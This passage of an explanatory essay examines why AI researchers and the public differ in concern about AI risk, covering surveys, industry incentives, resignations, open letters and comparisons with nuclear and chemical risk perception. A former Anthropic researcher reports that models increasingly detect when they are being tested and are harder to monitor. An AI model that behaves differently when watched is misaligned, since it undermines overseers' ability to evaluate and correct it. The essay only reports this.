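| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The drop among experts comes from only two people. The experts were people who said they knew the arguments about AI risk very well, which doesn't require any knowledge of machine learning.

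Before the event, attendees who knew the arguments well gave about the same risk estimates as those who didn't. But they had all chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, so newcomers who weren't already worried may have stayed away.

The survey had no control group, so it is also unclear how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have raised their estimates because they liked the speaker or could tell what answer he hoped for. They answered straight after the event, so the survey doesn't show whether the change lasted. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk.

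### Randomized experiments

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model to learn how developers train one, while a control group of 133 did a different activity. The first group then scored higher on AI literacy (55.2 against 51.4, a little over half a standard deviation). Their trust in AI fell by 0.43 points, but it also fell by 0.37 points in the control group, so the experiment gives little evidence that learning how AI works makes people trust it less. Trust may have fallen in both groups because both activities discussed AI's limitations.

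This is the closest thing to a direct test of the knowledge explanation, and it gives that explanation little support. People learned something about the technology, but their trust changed about as much as everyone else's. The test is weak, though, because one short activity teaches far less than a degree in machine learning, and it measured trust rather than concern about alignment.

Other recent experiments also measured something other than concern about losing control of AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants read about how language models work before they read about the risks. This is a good way to separate the effects of the two kinds of information, but the experiment measured trust in AI for health information. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested whether a warning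 makes people harder for a chatbot to persuade, which could happen without changing how much they fear losing control of AI.

Experiments with risk messages are more relevant, but most compare one message with another. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants read briefings about the risks of AI that either did or didn't describe AI in human terms. This comparison can show whether the wording matters, but not how participants would have responded if they had read nothing about risk.

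The largest of these studies, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, and warnings of catastrophe didn't distract them from those harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also concluded that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for campaign groups, which need messages that move people to act. Such messages may be quite different from those that change people's estimates of how hard alignment is.

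No known study has randomly assigned people to learn machine learning and then measured their concern about alignment, so the knowledge explanation has not been tested directly. A course lottery could provide such a test.

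## Careers, funding and public statements

The effects of incentives and selection should be visible outside surveys, in where researchers work, who funds them, and what they say when they leave a job. These records include people who would never answer a questionnaire, but they rarely show what someone believed before taking a job.

### Industry's share of the field

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to United States Census data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, 68 percent of them worked in industry by 2019, up from 48 percent in 2001. Over roughly the same period, earnings for the top 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000.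 The earnings of researchers who left universities for companies rose by 63 percent relative to those of similar people who changed jobs within academia.

More new AI PhDs are going into academia, which doesn't fit the picture of universities emptying out. Among new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada who went into industry, academia or government, the share entering industry fell from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The number entering industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145.

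Companies have far more money for research, though. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the American government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

Grace and colleagues found the same median risk estimates in industry and academia, but they invited people who had recently published. Researchers who leave academia for industry write 65 percent fewer papers a year, so many of those who build the most capable systems were probably not invited.

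Some researchers also work in both academia and industry. Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT, many top company laboratories let established academics keep their university posts part-time, and that professors disagree about whether this has become rarer. LeCun worked for Meta and New York University at the same time. If academics also depend on company money, similar answers from academic and industry researchers are weaker evidence against the incentive explanation.

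### Company money in universities

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to large technology companies. "Any tie" in the table includes past jobs, internships and student fellowships. The ethics group consists of professors with at least one recent paper on the ethics or social effects of AI.

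| Professors | Tie | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on AI | Research grant or award | 48 | 35 | 52 |
| Working on AI | Any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 |
| With an AI ethics paper | Research grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| With an AI ethics paper | Any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 |

Among AI professors whose history was known, 58 percent had received a grant or award and 88 percent had some tie. Counting every unknown case as a "no" lowers the figures to 36 and 56 percent. Either way, such ties are common at these universities, though Abdalla and Abdalla warn that elite departments attract more of this money than others. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded only about 9 percent of papers at the top AI conferences in 2022.

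Abdalla and Abdalla argue that company money can influence academics without anyone intending it, through repeated friendly contact with people who share the company's views. They also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". They didn't compare the opinions of funded and unfunded professors. Professors who wrote about AI ethics had received company grants at the same rate as AI professors in general (58 percent), so the money evidently didn't stop them from writing about harm, though it may have affected which harms they chose and what remedies they proposed.

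Company funding may not make researchers less worried about alignment in particular. Companies have commercial reasons to study alignment, since customers won't pay for a model that doesn't follow their instructions. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* reports that corporate research focuses more on alignment and pre-release testing than on problems such as bias in systems already in use. A professor with a company grant might therefore hear more about alignment than one without.

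### Who gains from calm and who gains from alarm

AI companies gain if customers and lawmakers think their products are safe, but some critics think they also benefit from alarm. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball writes that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, describes a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng accused large companies of stoking fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors.

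The companies have a lot at stake. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. The chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in the same month, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A slowdown would delay their products, but if it applied to everyone, it could also protect the companies already in front.

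Safety organizations have the opposite incentive. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys pointed out that these organizations' donors give because they think AI is dangerous. Someone known for early warnings would also lose standing if the danger turned out to be small. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which has an interest in public attention to AI risk.

A fair way to treat both sides is to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. Examples are a company scientist who calls the company's product dangerous and a safety specialist who says that a feared scenario has become less likely, as most of those surveyed by Clarke and colleagues did. This standard is hard to apply to someone like Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. His job depends both on alignment being a real problem and on Anthropic selling enough AI to pay him,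 so we can't tell from his employer which way he would be biased.

### Two changes of mind in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton's beliefs changed before he left Google. According to *Popular Science's 'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he told the company in March 2023 that he was leaving and went public at the start of May. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that he left because he was 75 and because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. According to CNN, he wanted to speak freely but did not leave in order to criticize Google.

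So Google's pay didn't prevent Hinton from becoming worried. But he was unusually free to leave, because he had sold a company to Google ten years earlier and was well past normal retirement age. His case is therefore weak evidence of what a 30-year-old with a mortgage would do.

Hinton worried for a technical reason, which Yoshua Bengio summarizes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Digital computers calculate exactly, and they can share what they have learned far faster than people, who exchange about 39 bits a second by speaking. A digital system that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would therefore end up well ahead of humans. Hinton saw this reason for concern because he knew how neural networks run on computers, and most laypeople wouldn't have thought of it.

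Bengio didn't change jobs. By his own account, he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on AI risk and understood the argument about misalignment, but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he thought it would probably differ so much from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. Gates heard much the same objections from researchers in 2022.

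When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. He had been working on giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, which he considered the main ability they lacked, and he now thought they might gain it soon. He changed his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He grew more concerned over the winter and spring, then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

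By 2023 he had known the safety arguments for about four years, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain why he was calm before then. He became worried when he began to expect the problem to matter sooner. He did most of his safety reading after he became worried. This kind of reverse causation, in which concern leads to reading, makes Field's correlations hard to interpret.

Bengio thinks self-image helped keep him calm. He had built his career on the idea that his work was good for humanity, and it was painful to consider that it might be destructive. Self-image is an incentive too, and it would affect professors as much as company staff. It can also work in the other direction once someone has publicly changed sides, and Bengio warns people in both camps, himself included, about self-serving bias. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he says he "would really like to be convinced that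 we need not worry". He is probably sincere, but people often remember changing their minds as a simpler process than it was.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned within days of each other. The team worked on controlling systems smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever was "confident" OpenAI would build safe and beneficial general AI, while Leike wrote that the company was long overdue in getting serious about the technology's implications.

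Both men had worked on alignment before they left, so leaving can't have caused their interest in it. Leike then joined Anthropic, which slightly raised the average concern about alignment there and slightly lowered it at the company he left, without anyone changing their mind. If many people choose employers that match their views, a comparison of opinions at the two companies would look like evidence that employers shape beliefs.

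In the same week, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. A former employee's silence before that release is poor evidence that they were unconcerned, since they may have been protecting their equity.

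The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks, to set up anonymous ways of reporting concerns, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously.

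The letter is fairly direct evidence that incentives affect what people say in public. It is much weaker evidence that incentives affect what people believe, and it gives no reason to think that anonymous surveys miss worries people keep to themselves.

### Resignations in 2026

People leave AI companies for many reasons, though news reports often treat a resignation as a judgment about AI risk. In February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four top figures who had publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic, planned to study poetry, and Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* reported that he was worried about several connected crises, not only AI. VKTR lists three others who left Anthropic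 around that time. Two wanted to start something new, and the third, a safety researcher, took a job at OpenAI.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is more informative because he wasn't a safety specialist. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation post, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Axios that models were becoming harder to monitor, and that it was "just a daily fact" of the work that they could detect when someone was testing them. He left because of this and the pressure to win.

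By his own account, Coxon became worried enough to leave, and he gave up shares in a company that was about to become one of the most valuable in the world. He kept his shares in OpenAI, though, and a post with more than 115 million views brings other rewards. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he was worried about what the race would lead it to do later.

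His departure is also a small example of selection. He was very worried, and a survey of people who train models at Anthropic would have included him in August but not in October.

Two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said. According to Nolan, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nolan compares that estimate with the AI Impacts survey, in which the median answer to a question about losing control of AI was 10 percent. But that question set no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, so Hubinger is a good deal more worried than the typical researcher.

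Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This was his impression rather than a count. If he is right, the usual claim that people with more expertise worry less is backwards inside these companies. But the pattern could also arise because worried people joined earlier. Suppose 40 of a company's first 50 employees joined because they were worried about AI, while only 380 of the next 950 were worried when they arrived. If the first 50 became the senior staff, 80 percent of senior staff would be worried, compared with 40 percent of the rest, even if nobody had learned anything.

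Two researchers left Google DeepMind in the same month. Kanchwala, in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that Bilal Chughtai thought progress in AI might be outpacing alignment research, and that Josh Engels thought advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. Hindustan Times reports in *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026) that Engels had been on the company's AGI safety team. He had therefore probably been concerned before he took the job, which makes his warning weaker evidence than Coxon's about ordinary machine learning researchers.

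In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the industry, accepts Coxon's post as evidence of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think but rejects the prediction that humanity could be gone within five years. That seems a sensible way to treat most of these resignations.

### Researchers who remain unworried

Yann LeCun has changed jobs, but in October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He also called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded".

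Besides his comparison with turbojets, LeCun has given a technical reason for this. He thinks that large language models won't lead to human-level AI, and that they are hard to control because they produce text one word at a time without planning. He expects them to be replaced by a different kind of system, which would predict the results of its actions and choose those that best met its objective, within limits built in by its designers. On this view, the ever larger language models that some people worry about aligning won't become very powerful.

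This argument depends on two forecasts: that language models will stall, and that designers will know which limits to build in. A system can stay within its limits and still do harm that nobody thought to rule out, like the delivery planner whose score left out noise. LeCun may have a good answer to this, but his expertise in neural networks supports the first forecast more than the second. The first forecast has become harder to defend, given what AI systems built around language models achieved in 2026.

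LeCun's views suit the company he now chairs, which would benefit if investors lost faith in language models. But he already held them at Meta, which was spending heavily on such models, so his present interests can't be the original cause. Ng has also kept his views through several jobs. He has dismissed fears of superintelligence since at least 2015 and has had a financial interest in AI for most of that time. Because his opinions and interests have both been steady, it isn't possible to compare his views before and after a change in his interests.

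### What signatures can count

Open letters are good evidence that many leading researchers worry about AI, so it is wrong to say that no serious expert does. Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, and Obsolete notes that Altman and the heads of other top AI laboratories signed after them.

In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed another statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Altman had not signed when the statement came out. That doesn't necessarily mean he had become less worried since 2023, because the ban would have stopped his company's main project, while the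 earlier statement called only for treating AI risk as a priority.

The largest statement by company staff is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic.

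We can't calculate the share of staff who are worried from the number of signatures, partly because we don't know how many people could have signed. If 10,000 could have, about 12 percent did, but if 100,000 could have, only about 1 percent did. Those who didn't sign include people who disagreed, people who never saw the letter and people who feared their manager's reaction. Employees who weren't worried had no statement of their own to sign. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, some people may have felt awkward about not signing.

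The signatories also give quite different reasons in their comments, only some of which require thinking that alignment is hard. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow to survive. Dawn Song of Meta stressed that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software, which is mainly a worry about misuse. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI's possible effects to electricity's, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and concluded that society should be deliberate about introducing AI.

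### Who enters and who leaves

The best records of researchers' careers track employers and pay. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin that found 211 departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 to take jobs in industry and 62 to found companies. Neither this study nor the one by Akcigit and colleagues recorded researchers' views on AI risk.

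Employment records can still give a rough estimate of one effect of selection. By 2019, women made up 29 percent of AI researchers in academia and 23 percent in industry, a difference of 6 points. Female experts in Pew's survey were 27 points less likely than men to expect AI to be good for the country. Multiplying the two differences gives less than 2 points, so the proportion of women explains only a small part of the 8-point gap between Pew's company and university experts.

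Researchers have studied moves into safety work much less, although the selection explanation depends on them. These moves probably have little effect on the survey results. In 2023, 38 percent of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Suppose the whole field had 42,000 members, as many as Akcigit and colleagues followed, and 1,000 of them had moved into safety work because they were worried. Counting them as machine learning researchers again would raise the worried share from 38 to about 39.5 percent. Raising it to 50 percent would take about 8,000 such moves, but rough estimates in 2025 put the entire AI safety field at only about a thousand people.

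People who never enter machine learning could matter much more, because there are so many of them. Stanford HAI reports that the number of students majoring in computer science at American four-year universities fell by 11 percent between 2024 and 2025, and links the decline to a worse job market for young programmers. Some students may have stayed away because they thought AI was dangerous, but enrolment figures don't include students' reasons.

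## Technologies that experts judged safer than the public did

Very advanced AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check who is right about its dangers. The public also feared nuclear power, industrial chemicals and genetically modified food more than scientists did, and people have now lived with all three for decades. Social scientists have used these technologies to test some explanations for this disagreement that nobody has properly tested on AI.

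### What people meant by risk

The best-known early comparison is *Rating the Risks* (1979), in which the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others relative to it, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky.

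| Group | People | Rank of nuclear power (1 = most risky) |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters members | 40 | 1 |
| College students | 30 | 1 |
| Active Club members (business and professional people) | 25 | 8 |
| Experts | 15 | 20 |

The 15 experts worked on assessing risks and included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer. They weren't a panel of nuclear engineers, so their low risk rating for nuclear power is weak evidence about whether understanding reactors makes people less worried about them.

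The experts rated X-rays, surgery, swimming and ordinary electric power as riskier than the other groups did. They differed from those groups in how closely their ratings followed the number of deaths. For the 25 hazards with usable estimates of annual deaths, the correlation between those estimates and perceived risk was 0.92 among the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 in the other groups. The squared correlations show that the experts' ratings shared about 85 percent of their variation with the death estimates, compared with 25 to 38 percent for the laypeople's ratings. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean expected deaths per year.

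Laypeople also considered other things. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked about nine qualities of each hazard, such as how much people dread it, how familiar it is and whether they choose to face it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on all the undesirable qualities. The League members' and students' risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, the chance that an accident would be fatal, and their own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' ratings were not related to any of the nine qualities.

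Much like the public, the experts saw nuclear power as dreaded, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, but they did not count these qualities when they rated its risk. The two groups therefore partly meant different things by "risk", which none of the four explanations for the AI gap fully covers. The German AI survey may have had a milder form of this problem, since its experts gave the loss of their privacy a higher risk score than the destruction of humanity.

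There was also a factual disagreement about how bad an accident could be. Almost 40 percent of the laypeople expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had calculated that the worst credible accident would promptly kill 3,300 people. It put the odds against such an accident in the next year at about two million to one, assuming 100 reactors.

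### How the nuclear forecasts turned out

The experts' 1979 judgments about deaths from nuclear power have held up well. Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far, killed about 30 people within a few months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that the accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people, though other estimates are higher. Coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, mostly through air pollution.

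The official calculations of how often reactor accidents happen look too confident. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 years in total, so the estimate implies about one meltdown. Since the study came out in 1975, at least six power reactor cores have partly or wholly melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Saint-Laurent in France, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The study covered American designs, and excluding the French and Soviet reactors, which had other designs, still leaves four. Official reviewers had recognized the study's overconfidence by 1978, when they wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated".

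The public was therefore wrong about how dangerous nuclear power is compared with other hazards, but it had some reason to distrust engineers' estimates of the odds of an accident. Engineers can understand a reactor in detail and still overlook a way it could fail, such as a tsunami flooding the backup generators.

### Whether experts differ from the public at all

People came to treat the famous 1979 result as a general fact about experts. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts and laypeople also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to correlate with risk judgments.

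Differences in gender mix can create a gap between experts and the public. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) surveyed British toxicologists, and two-thirds of the respondents were men. For 27 of the 29 hazards, the women were more likely than the men to call the risk moderate or high. Compared with a public sample that was half women, these toxicologists would look less concerned even if their expertise had no effect on their judgments.

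Testing whether experts judge risks more accurately than the public is harder than testing whether the two groups differ, because it requires hazards with known death rates. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, found only one earlier study of how accurately experts judged the size of risks, and it had used 15 experts. They compared insurance underwriters, who assess risks for a living, with university students, and report that both groups were quite good at ranking causes of death. This is easier than judging a new technology, since most people have a rough idea of what kills people, but the result is a reason not to assume that a professional's ranking must be better than an amateur's.

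Rowe and Wright criticized the evidence for a difference, but a lack of good evidence doesn't prove that no difference exists. Larger surveys have found gaps that look too wide for demographics to explain, though the surveys also suggest that technical knowledge isn't the only cause.

### Nuclear waste

In 1990 a team from the University of New Mexico surveyed people in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities and bitter arguments about the waste. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, reports the results. The scientists in the survey belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and worked in fields ranging from physics and engineering to biology and medicine. About two-thirds of the scientists the team wrote to replied, a far higher response rate than in any of the surveys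 of AI researchers.

The table shows the percentage of each group who saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk.

| Group | Replies | Producing nuclear energy | Temporary storage | Transport | Permanent storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group | 947 | 69 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| General public | 1,098 | 52 | 59 | 65 | 56 |
| Business association members | 821 | 29 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
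| State legislators | 98 | 28 | 36 | 27 | 27 |
| Scientists | 1,011 | 26 | 31 | 28 | 25 |

The business people and legislators were nearly as calm as the scientists, who were, for example, 37 points less worried than the public about transport. Most of the business people and legislators presumably knew little physics, so something else probably made them calm. They may have been older, richer or more often male than the public, or more inclined to trust the authorities. If the survey had included only the scientists and the public, its results would have seemed to strongly support the knowledge explanation.

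The scientists still considered the waste hazardous, rating the need for government action at 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 8.5 among the public. Both groups rated the need for action on radioactive waste above the average for six other hazards, including handguns and coal power.

The public answered by telephone and the other groups by post, which could have affected the gap. Funding from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons and waste, could also have affected it, though it is hard to see how this would have changed people's answers.

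### Physicists, biologists and their employers

A survey that treats scientists as one group can't show whether the relevant kind of expertise matters. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same people, by discipline and employer. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent.

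It is unclear which of these groups knows more about nuclear waste. A physicist understands how waste decays and how much shielding it needs, and a biologist understands what it does to bone marrow if the shielding fails. Each could attribute the other's opinion to ignorance. Something similar may be happening in AI, where the reinforcement learning researchers Gates interviewed accepted the alignment argument more often than the computer vision researchers did.

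The disciplines could also have attracted different kinds of people. The life scientists' dislike of imposing risks on others is a moral view, which people don't learn from lab work. Someone who held it at 18 might have found ecology more appealing than nuclear engineering. This favours the selection explanation, but each scientist answered the survey only once, so it can't show what they thought before they chose a field.

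Perceived risk also varied by employer, whatever the scientists' field. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than business consultants and those at federal organizations or private laboratories. In these two states, federal organizations ran weapons laboratories and were trying to open a waste repository. The incentive explanation predicts this pattern, but it could also have other causes. A person who thinks plutonium is too dangerous to handle is unlikely to apply for a job at Los Alamos, and a person who works there may have seen colleagues handle it safely for years. With about a thousand respondents, even a fairly small difference would be statistically significant.

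In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argues that experts see risks much as the public does, except for risks they are responsible for managing, which they judge to be far smaller than the public does. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts*, which summarizes his work, adds that experts rated radon gas as high a risk as the public did, although radon is also a source of radiation.

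The radon result fits both the incentive and knowledge explanations. Radon seeps into houses from the ground, and no nuclear company is to blame for it, so the experts may have been calm only about radiation that their own industry produced. But radon is also one of the main causes of lung cancer after smoking. An expert who simply knew the death statistics would rate radon high and reactors low, just as the ratings of Slovic's 15 experts followed those statistics. A better test would be how nuclear experts rate a danger that they manage and that has a bad safety record.

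If Sjöberg is right, machine learning researchers should be least worried about the systems they build and test themselves. The surveys of AI researchers didn't include a question about this. Samuel Marks says that Anthropic's more senior staff are more concerned, which would count against this prediction.

*Risk Perception by Politicians and the Public* (2008) suggests another reason for experts' calm besides pay. How often politicians and members of the public talked with others about a nuclear issue was related to their attitude towards it, which the study interprets as people confirming each other's opinions. Both groups were quite negative about a local waste repository, while experts were positive. The same process could explain the difference. An engineer who has lunch every day with five people who think the repository is safe hears the same opinion from all five, though they may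 all have learned it from one report. People at an AI safety organization could reinforce each other's worries in the same way.

### Distrust of the people in charge

Much of the public's worry about nuclear waste may have been about the people managing it. *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) traces the fear partly to nuclear weapons and partly to the mishandling of waste at military sites. The link to weapons fits the reference class explanation, since someone who compares a waste dump with Hiroshima will see more danger in it than someone who compares it with a coal ash pond. But the government had in fact mishandled waste, and someone who knew no physics could reasonably expect it to do so again.

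Political views can also influence opinions about risk. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argue that some influential groups' concern about new technologies was partly a substitute for criticism of American society. The New Mexico team found that ideology was an important predictor of perceived risk among legislators but not among scientists. This gives some reason to trust the scientists' judgements, but it does not address their employers' influence on them.

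So far, stored civilian waste has done very little harm to people's health, as the scientists expected. But the public's distrust has also been fairly well justified. In February 2014 a drum of military waste burst in the federal repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico, because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with the wrong absorbent, an organic cat litter. Nobody was badly hurt, but the repository stopped taking waste for almost three years. Three decades of experience also can't show that permanent storage will work for the thousands of years required.

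### Toxicologists and the dose

The best evidence for the knowledge explanation comes from research on chemicals. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarizes a study of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Neil had published the full study in 1992 under the name Nancy Kraus. The researchers based their questions on the fundamental principles of toxicology, the first of which is that the dose makes the poison.

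Most people know that two aspirins help a headache and a whole bottle can kill. But the Portland residents tended to see other chemicals as either safe or dangerous, and to treat even a tiny exposure to a dangerous one as almost certain harm. Fewer than half of them, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample, recognized that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical doesn't make a person likely to get cancer. Forty percent of the Portland sample said they did everything they could to avoid contact with chemicals.

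This is a clear mistake that a toxicology course would correct, and people who make it tend to worry more. People with more education also gave answers slightly closer to the toxicologists'. If the knowledge explanation is right, experts and laypeople should differ most on technical questions like this one.

Even here, knowledge doesn't explain everything. In a Canadian follow-up, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues compared 150 toxicologists with 1,506 members of the public. The public was more likely to choose "high risk" for 36 of the 38 hazards on a list that included crime, street drugs and AIDS as well as pesticides. Toxicologists have no special knowledge of crime, so their lower ratings must partly reflect something else about them, such as safer neighbourhoods or a calmer temperament. Toxicologists who saw more risk in one hazard also tended to see more in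 the others, even when the hazards had little in common. For example, their ratings of nuclear power and street drugs correlated at 0.32.

The toxicologists did consider some hazards serious. In the British survey, 80 percent of them called cigarette smoking a high risk and 50 percent said the same of asbestos, both of which had already killed a great many people by then.

### What changes when a test finds cancer

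The toxicology surveys also contain some of the clearest evidence on incentives. Toxicologists often test chemicals on rats and mice, and have to decide whether the results apply to people. The table gives the percentage who agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and the percentage who agreed that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans.

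| Survey | Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22 | 49 | 53 |
| Canada, 1993 | Animal reactions predict human ones | 68 | 72 | 68 |
| Canada, 1993 | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42 | 58 | 56 |
| Britain, 1994 | Animal reactions predict human ones | 52 | 37 | 50 |
| Britain, 1994 | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 30 | 39 | 35 |

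Industry toxicologists generally trusted animal tests about as much as anyone did, and in Britain they trusted them more than academics did. When a test had found cancer, their agreement that it could be trusted was 26 points lower in Canada and 22 points lower in Britain. Among academics, agreement was 13 points lower in Canada and 2 points higher in Britain. One would expect this pattern if employers' interests affected scientists' judgment, because a company can sell a chemical that passes an animal test but may have to withdraw one that fails.

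Toxicologists can reasonably doubt an animal study that finds a chemical causes cancer. The animals get huge doses, which can damage tissue and cause tumours that a normal dose wouldn't, and 86 percent of the British toxicologists thought such studies overestimate human risk for this reason. But academic toxicologists know this too, so it doesn't explain why industry toxicologists changed their answer so much more.

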